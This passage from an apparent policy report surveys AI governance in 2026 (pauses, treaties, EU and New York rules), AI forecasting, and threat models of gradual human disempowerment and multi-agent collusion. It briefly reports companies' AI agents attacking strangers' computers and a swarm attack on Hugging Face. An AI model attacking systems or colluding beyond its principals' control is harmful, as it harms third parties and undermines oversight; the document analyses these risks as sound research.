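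China objected to who would set the rules. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep American dominance. The plan's chip restrictions make this reading understandable. Amodei asks China to cooperate on safety, but his essay also says that the United States should stay ahead of it.

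Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build it first and the world would lose the benefits. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everybody. His answer would be useful because it would separate his doubts about coordination from his belief that companies can build the technology safely.

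### A hotline for undefined incidents

On 29 September, two weeks after calling the fear of AI a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. ("Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI of any kind.) The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it doesn't require anyone to slow down, though Trump called it "morally binding".

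A few days earlier, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed in Washington to hold regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans write "SI" and the Chinese "AI".

A channel between the US and China could be valuable if one country's AI agents broke into the other's power grid and nobody knew whether it was a deliberate attack. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who staffs each end of the line. A stolen model, a computer intrusion and a market crash would need different people to handle them. The article also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who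 considers an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum safety rules, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes only a pledge of closer cooperation and no major breakthrough. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the most specific claim, from Bessent, that the two leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes and that AI shouldn't be autonomous in major military actions. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Xi said more generally that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

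Bessent's version would go further than the November 2024 agreement, in which Xi and President Biden said humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, he announced it in a television interview, and neither government has explained how the other could check its compliance. The United States also tightened restrictions on chip sales to China days before the summit.

Checking compliance would be difficult even if both governments wanted it. The 1963 nuclear test ban covered tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Amodei compares a speed limit on self-improving AI with SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the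 same from outside as one where it is answering questions. Inspectors inside the building could tell the difference, so a treaty limiting the pace of AI development would depend on something like Amodei's embedded evaluators in both China and America.

### The promise to stop alone

In 2023 Anthropic tried to precommit by promising to pause development of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. But no outsider could enforce the promise, and the company rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

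The leader in Armstrong's model behaves almost exactly this way when everybody's capability is public. A company with a large lead can be careful, but it takes fewer precautions as its rivals catch up. Anthropic's managers may still have believed in the danger when they made the change, and decided that a pause would achieve little if a less careful competitor took their place. But a promise that lapses when the race gets close gives people less protection just as the danger grows.

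Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work later in the year.

| Company | Announced | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August | Some training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic | August | Training in its riskier simulated settings | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | September | Most training and tool use of its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
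| Anthropic | November | The first stage of training for its next main model | At least six weeks |

The earlier pauses followed security failures, so they show that companies can react, which is easier than acting on a forecast. Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence of planning. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. The company was moving more than a hundred people to safety and security work, and he promised to extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. Smaller experiments continue, which will make up some of the lost time.

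There are less generous explanations. OhmyNews notes that the announcement came just after Google released a strong competitor, and that Anthropic released a new model after the September essay. Six weeks is also a short delay when each generation of models takes many months to build. But Anthropic did give something up, because it had gone public eleven days earlier and its new shareholders presumably want the next model soon. OpenAI likewise says its September pause hurt its competitive position, and adds that it doesn't know what other companies are doing.

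Each company decided for itself when to stop and will decide when to start again, so the pauses don't solve the problem that led Anthropic to weaken its promise in February. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, M. G. Siegler (2026) compared the mood in August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but he noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement of this kind. Racing officials can also punish a driver who ignores the flag.

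The evaluators are meant to fill part of this gap. Anthropic has begun to work with them, but thezvi writes that neither it nor OpenAI has yet given them the full access an employee has, because both companies have trade secrets to protect. Outsiders may not learn much from a risk report either. Since January, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and thezvi says Anthropic wrote one document for the law and kept another as its real policy. He doubts that rules for risk reports could stop a company that wanted to get around them.

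### Fines from two governments

Some of the companies' obligations are now legally enforceable rather than voluntary. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

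The European Union has meanwhile postponed other parts of the same law. Companies that use AI for sensitive purposes, such as choosing whom to hire, were due to meet strict requirements from August 2026. Parliament and the member states moved this to December 2027, and gave AI built into products such as medical devices until August 2028. The Commission argued that the technical standards weren't ready, which is a reasonable ground for delay, but European politicians were also worried about falling behind the United States and China. The postponed duties mostly concern unfair or unsafe uses of AI, while the rules in force cover the dangers that Amodei writes about.

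New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic has just raised $81.3 billion, about 27,000 times the larger fine, so concern for its reputation will probably restrain it more than the fines will.

The US federal government could still override such state laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state regulation of AI, but Trump later signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. Amodei wants Congress to set minimum standards that states can exceed. Congress may be more likely to do this from January, when the Democrats take control of both houses, but a bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

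| Measure | What it requires | What happens to a company or state that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nothing | Nothing |
| White House accord | Internal controls and an auditor | Embarrassment |
| US–China channel | Communication about incidents | The other side may stop answering |
| EU rules for general models | Risk assessment and incident reports | A fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover |
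| New York law | Safety plans and incident reports | A fine of up to $3 million |

None of these measures restricts how fast a company may develop its models. The laws with penalties mostly require companies to look for dangers and report them to the authorities, and no law yet requires them to slow down if they find one.

### Can they bind themselves?

One can read this record as proof that the parties can't bind themselves. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause when competition increased. The companies agreed in principle to slow down, then left each company to choose its own pace. Trump signed only an accord without penalties, and the United States restricted China's chips in the same month as it discussed safety with China's president. If commitments always loosen when they become hard to keep, those made in 2026 should loosen too.

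The other reading is that binding commitments usually start small and get stricter later, as the Montreal Protocol did. Two years ago no regulator could fine an AI company for hiding a serious risk in its models, and few outsiders could observe how those models were trained. EU regulators can now impose such fines, and outside evaluators have at least limited access. American and Chinese officials also have a reason to meet again, which may matter when the first serious incident involves both countries.

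The first reading fits every measure that would slow a company down, and the second fits the rules on disclosure. The optimists' case would be much stronger if the companies accepted a limit they couldn't lift on their own, or if a government delayed a model a profitable company wanted to release. It would be weaker if Anthropic resumed training in January without meeting its own security standards, or if Congress replaced the state laws with something milder.

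Poor foresight explains some of the failures. The companies didn't expect their own agents to attack strangers' computers, and nobody can say at what level of ability a model becomes too dangerous to train. The American and Chinese governments have set up a channel for incidents but haven't publicly defined what counts as an incident. Better tests, inspectors and shared incident reports would help with all three problems.

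More precise forecasts would help much less with the problem behind Anthropic's change of policy in February. Its managers were already worried, and a better forecast would not have stopped their competitors. They needed a rule that also applied to those competitors, and a way to check that everyone obeyed it. The companies' agreement to slow down needs both too, but competition law may prevent them from turning it into a contract.

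Trump's position combines both problems. If he thinks the danger is a hoax, evidence could change his mind. But he also thinks that whoever wins AI wins, and a president who believed that might still want to race even if he accepted the danger. In the Leuven model, evidence can also change the incentives, because the laggard stops sprinting once it fears a catastrophe enough. This gives the United States a reason to share with China what it learns about dangerous AI, even while it withholds its chips. According to the New Indian Express, Amodei's September essay has one sentence about sharing such data with Beijing and three paragraphs about chips.

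## Will AI improve or weaken humanity's ability to plan?

AI, which governments and companies find so hard to control, could also change how well they plan. In *On the emergence of history's reins* (also known as "The Choice Transition"), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas ask which forces best explain what was happening in the world at different times. Ten billion years ago the answer was physics, ten million years ago it was biological evolution, and ten thousand years ago it was increasingly culture. Each force gave rise to the next without any foresight. Early human culture also developed mostly without foresight, and people made cheese long before they knew about bacteria.

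Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think humans plan ahead well only on a small or medium scale, as when they put up a building or vaccinate a country. People rarely try to decide what international politics should look like in fifty years, and they often fail when they do. The framers of the American constitution and the early communists tried to steer history, but their efforts had consequences they didn't expect. Many features of the modern world arose without anyone choosing them. For example, millions of people wanted to eat meat, markets supplied it, and the result was factory farming, which many people find repugnant.

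Deliberate steering could come to dominate if some powerful person or group were farsighted enough to understand and shape new forces, cared a lot about the long term, and coordinated well enough to carry out their decisions. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas call this shift the Choice Transition and think it very likely to happen eventually. It wouldn't require a singleton, because many factions could keep making most decisions separately as long as they could stop developments that none of them wanted.

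The shift might also be permanent. Evolution couldn't stop culture from taking over, but a group that foresaw its rivals could block them, perhaps for as long as civilisation lasted. That group might be a democratic world republic, an immortal dictator or an AI.

To hold power permanently, a group would have to control changes within itself as well as foresee what its rivals will do. Ruling groups have often lost power because they quarrelled over the succession or their own officials stopped obeying. AI could remove some of these weaknesses, since a machine needn't die. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas admit that the world might grow more complicated as fast as anybody's foresight improves, in which case no group would ever foresee enough to make its power permanent.

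They expect AI to both help and hurt humanity's ability to plan. It could improve forecasts and help people reach agreements, but it could also concentrate power, because an elite that doesn't need workers has less reason to share power with them. Or it could make competition so fierce that anyone who tried to steer the future would be outcompeted. A company today can spend some of its profits on its owners' values and survive, partly because its rivals can't expand overnight and are also run by people with consciences. Rivals run by AI might expand much faster and have no conscience.

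### From last place to first

The evidence is strongest on foresight, and it has changed quickly. Metaculus (2026), a platform for forecasting real events, reported in February that people were still better forecasters than AI. It projected that AI would overtake its ordinary users by April and its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a post on the EA Forum, gives AI bots' scores against the professionals in four earlier contests.

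| Contest | Bots' score against professionals | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

The score compares the logarithms of the probabilities each side gave to the actual outcome, and zero is a draw. A score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave the actual outcome a 41 per cent chance where the professionals gave it 50 per cent. The bots seem to have fallen further behind during the year, but the intervals overlap and the questions changed, so this could be chance.

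The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that the gap has probably closed on a different test. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others automatically from databases, such as those of economic statistics. Nobody knows the answers when the models make their forecasts, so the models can't have seen them in training.

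On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Entrants predicted things such as the price of oil and whether any American state would restrict data centres, and those who were closest to the truth for longest scored the most points. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them, so quite small organisations may soon be able to afford good forecasts. But the people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the best forecasters, and its questions look only four months ahead.

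Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticises the claim that AI models match superforecasters on ForecastBench. It points out that the superforecasters' results come from a single exercise in 2024, so the models are being compared with an old score. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment sells human forecasts and has an interest in making it.

*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different problem. On questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's own price. By 11 August it had tested 527 forecasters, and none, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten that price. Parity between people and machines on these questions may mean little more than that both stay close to the market price.

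### Levees that seem to cause floods

A planner also needs to know what will happen if she does one thing rather than another. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten) that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement and think the best humans are still ahead.

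Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose half the towns in a valley are on low ground and have levees, which cut their chance of a flood this decade from 20 to 10 per cent. The others are on hills, have no levees and have a 2 per cent chance. A forecaster who knows only whether a town has a levee should say 10 per cent if it does and 2 per cent if it doesn't. Both numbers are right, but a mayor who thought they showed the effect of levees would tear hers down. To help her, the forecaster has to compare low towns that have levees with low towns that don't.

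An AI could do this by forecasting many combinations of relevant facts. Ten yes-or-no facts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a team of people but not for a machine. Checking the forecasts is harder, because history happens only once. Researchers at the institute are therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

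Long-range forecasts are hard to check because it takes decades to see whether they were right. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud described a way to avoid the wait. Researchers could train a model only on text from before 1950, say, and test how well it predicts what happened next. They would have to make sure that the training data included nothing written later.

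Forecasts about AI have been unusually poor. Alexander says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. This summer they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, during 2026. Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, which may work badly for a technology that keeps doing new things. So AI forecasters may be least reliable about how fast governments need to act on AI.

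There may also be a limit to what anyone can foresee. Weather forecasts become useless about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic, and politics could have a similar limit. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander thinks it about 70 per cent likely that AI will become far better at forecasting than the best humans and 30 per cent likely that it will level off near them.

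### The weather in Beijing on 5 July 2050

Accurate forecasts help only if somebody uses them. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds have been the quickest buyers, though Mantic, one of the start-ups, has also worked for the British government. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with a rival start-up, Preseen, suggests that making accurate forecasts may prove easier than deciding how to use them.

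Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Save 2050*, propose a system for humanity as a whole. People, institutions and AI programs around the world would register their predictions, and the system would combine them into simulated futures that anyone could search. They think a civilisation needs a model of itself before it can regulate itself, and that this system would be that model.

One of their sample questions is what the weather and rush-hour traffic in Beijing will be like on the evening of 5 July 2050. If weather forecasts fail after about two weeks, the system can only answer the weather part with the average for July. A bigger problem is that its main purpose is to predict the future, not to intervene in it. Like the climate panel, it would produce forecasts without being able to act on them.

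The system would also reward people whose predictions come true. Suppose a doctor predicts an epidemic, and the government believes her and prevents it. Her forecast now looks wrong, although it was useful because it helped prevent the epidemic. Zhang and his co-authors recognise that predictions can change what they predict, and they want forecasters to register the conditions attached to each prediction. The doctor would then have to say that she expects an epidemic if the government does nothing. AI has had difficulty with conditional forecasts of this kind.

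### A machine that drafts the compromise

People who agree about what will happen still have to agree about what to do. In "AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation" (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could help them do so. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one with the best predicted ranking overall. The model then revised that statement in response to the members' criticisms. Participants preferred the model's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided.

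This is encouraging, but agreeing on a statement is easier than agreeing on who pays. If members accept the statement for incompatible reasons, they may only have postponed the argument, like the members of Pettit's committees.

AI can also bargain. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which negotiated with one another more than 180,000 times. Warm negotiators did better overall, while domineering ones were especially good at getting a larger share for themselves. A state that cared mainly about its share might therefore use a domineering negotiator.

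Cotton-Barratt and Douglas suggest that such negotiators could work out far more deals than busy officials have time for. Two governments could also give their secrets to AI negotiators and delete the negotiators afterwards, so that neither side learned the other's secrets. They also suggest AI inspectors that could check what a company was doing without revealing its designs. This might help Amodei's evaluators, who haven't had full access because of trade secrets.

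These proposals would help most when talks fail because they are slow or because the parties can't reveal what they know. In the five-state game, where nothing is hidden, they would help only if AI could also check or enforce the payments. The states would then have to agree on whose AI to trust.

Sandberg suggests that aligned AI, which has goals that fit with people's own, might eventually become a component of a more autonomous humanity, or even a key coordinating factor in it. He also says that a truthful civilisation keeps its model of itself in line with its actual state, and AI could plausibly help with that. But he thinks loss of autonomy may be one of the main threats from AI. People could lose the practical power to survive and thrive, or the ability to make their own moral choices.

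The AI's role therefore matters a lot. A program that collects objections and drafts a treaty leaves the decision to people, who can reject the draft. If the program settled their disagreements itself, the result would look more like Hobbes's single spokesman deciding for a group than like the group deciding for itself.

### When the state stops needing you

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of how AI could make humanity less able to choose its future. It argues that people could lose control of their civilisation even if AI never rebelled and every program did what its owner asked.

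They first ask why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. Voting and consumer choice are part of the answer, but they think the fact that these systems can't function without people may matter more. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. Businesses therefore need people as workers and customers. Governments need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

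If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on employing people will lose out to those that don't. Wages will then fall as a share of the economy, so people will have less influence over what it produces. Governments will collect more tax from AI companies and less from workers, so they will have less reason to look after workers.

A government that gets most of its tax from AI companies instead of workers loses less revenue if it neglects its schools. If workers pay 90 of every 100 units of tax and the neglect eventually makes them produce a tenth less, the government loses 9 units. If AI companies pay the 90 and workers pay only 10, it loses 1. Duvenaud told Wiblin that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He, Kulveit and their colleagues compare a government funded mainly by AI companies to those of oil states, which depend less on their citizens and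 can more easily ignore them.

Culture could change in a similar way. Kulveit and colleagues, like Hanson, think that ruinous customs used to die out with the communities that adopted them. But an ideology that AI programs spread among themselves wouldn't need a thriving human community to survive.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to correct the economy, or on public opinion to correct the state, can just move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can go on buying things, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The companies can also spend their growing wealth on lobbying against limits on AI. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but decide very little. In the worse one, AI outbids them for land and energy until they can't afford basic necessities.

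Losing economic value is less certain to lead to losing political power than this suggests. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments take care not to upset them, because they vote. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one. In both cases, however, people still staff the courts, count the votes and serve in the army. No country has tried to run a democracy with machines doing those jobs.

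Duvenaud's favourite historical example also supports the milder outcome better than the worse one. English aristocrats owned the land and had all the political connections, yet most of the wealth of the industrial revolution went to other people. As far as he knows, the aristocrats ended up a little poorer but didn't starve. He still thinks there is a 70 to 80 per cent chance that humanity will lose much of what it values by 2100. He admits he can't rule out people keeping a small share of the wealth for ever, so the figure is a personal judgement rather than a calculation.

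Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedbacks that make the problem worse and leave out those that would slow it down, such as people organising against AI. He also points out that people respond to what they expect. If a bank's customers believe it is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious conflict before the AI exists.

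Kulveit and colleagues would reply that people may see what is happening but be unable to stop it, because any company or country that slows down falls behind. The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. Employees of AI companies organised and asked for ways to slow down, as Jedlička would expect, but none of the agreements that followed limits how fast a company may develop AI.

Better measurements would help settle the question. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of the economy that goes to AI rather than to labour or capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Their theory would look much weaker if wages shrank as a share of the economy for decades while governments kept extending people's rights.

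### The official who wouldn't sign

Some writers think artificial agents have long been running much of society. Kuipers argued in 2012 that corporations are intelligent artificial creatures that already share the planet with people, and that they deserve more attention than the risk of robots taking over. Bach has similarly compared AI to government agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines.

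An agency can behave in a way that none of its staff would choose. An FDA official who approves a drug that kills people is likely to be publicly blamed. She is less likely to be blamed for delaying a drug that would have saved just as many, because the people who die won't know she was responsible. So the FDA could be too slow even if its staff are kind and clever, much as an AI can learn to maximise its score in training without doing what its designers wanted.

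But the comparison fails where it matters most for gradual disempowerment, because people inside an agency can refuse to go along with it. In 1960 a company asked the FDA to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of its safety was poor and kept asking for more, despite pressure from the company. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries.

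An AI reviewer might have been just as careful. But if it hadn't been, every copy of it would probably have made the same mistake, and there would have been no colleague with a different conscience. Companies run by people also can't make decisions faster than their staff can meet and discuss them, and they can't duplicate their best engineer. So society's record of coping with corporations is only weak evidence that it could cope with corporations that had no people in them.

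### A hundred and one copies

AI systems might also form groups that act as one. "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, divides failures among interacting AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It also warns of emergent agency, in which a group of systems has abilities or goals that no single system has. Testing each system alone might not reveal this, just as asking each member of the chemical company's board whether to halt the line wouldn't tell you what the board would decide.

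After the attack on Hugging Face, the warning is no longer only theoretical. But the attack doesn't prove that the swarm was a group agent, because individuals can act together without forming one, as the strangers on Pettit's beach did.

If AI systems did form group agents, they might plan better than human groups in some ways. Copies of one model could share information instantly, and they wouldn't have a personal stake like the plant manager's bonus. But their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right than it seemed. Suppose that each of 101 advisers is right 60 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, but if they are copies that all make the same mistakes, it is right only 60 per cent of the time, even though every vote is unanimous. Some forecasting start-ups try to reduce this problem by having models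 from different companies debate the answer, according to Hindustan Times.

### Nobody voted for farming

People can lose control of the future only if they have some control over it now. Ben Garfinkel, writing on the EA Forum, doubts that they do. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that large states, slavery and new diseases should follow. He argues that no generation really gets to choose the future as long as societies compete strongly or change at random.

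He therefore suggests three clearer ways to describe what could go wrong with AI:

- Even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them.
- People might be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in.
- Humanity might miss a rare chance to take control of its future by coordinating well and then making some of its choices permanent.

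Any of these could happen even if AI did roughly what its users wanted. Garfinkel compares the missed chance to the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear weapons under international control. The plan failed for political reasons that a different bomb design wouldn't have changed.

One reader replied that humanity can lose the potential to control its future without ever having had control. That seems right, but it matters only if humanity has that potential. In "Will Humanity Choose Its Future?" (2023), Guive Assadi considers what such control would take. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He thinks people might avoid such a future if there were a world government, if states cooperated very strongly, or if defence became much easier than attack.

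If defence were that easy, a community could live as it liked without more competitive neighbours overrunning it. This is the only one of Assadi's routes that doesn't require humanity to decide anything together, so it would suit a civilisation that is bad at joint decisions. But communities would still need to agree about anything they shared, such as the atmosphere. It is also unclear whether AI will favour defenders, because a program that finds weaknesses in a power grid can help attackers as well as the engineers who want to repair them.

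Garfinkel adds that missing the chance to take control would be bad only if the people who took it would choose a better future than we would get by default. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas quote a related warning from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* (1943), that a generation able to make its descendants whatever it pleased would leave them weaker. They think a generation with such power could let later ones change course but probably wouldn't, because people who want a particular future can usually do more to bring it about by keeping control than by giving it up.
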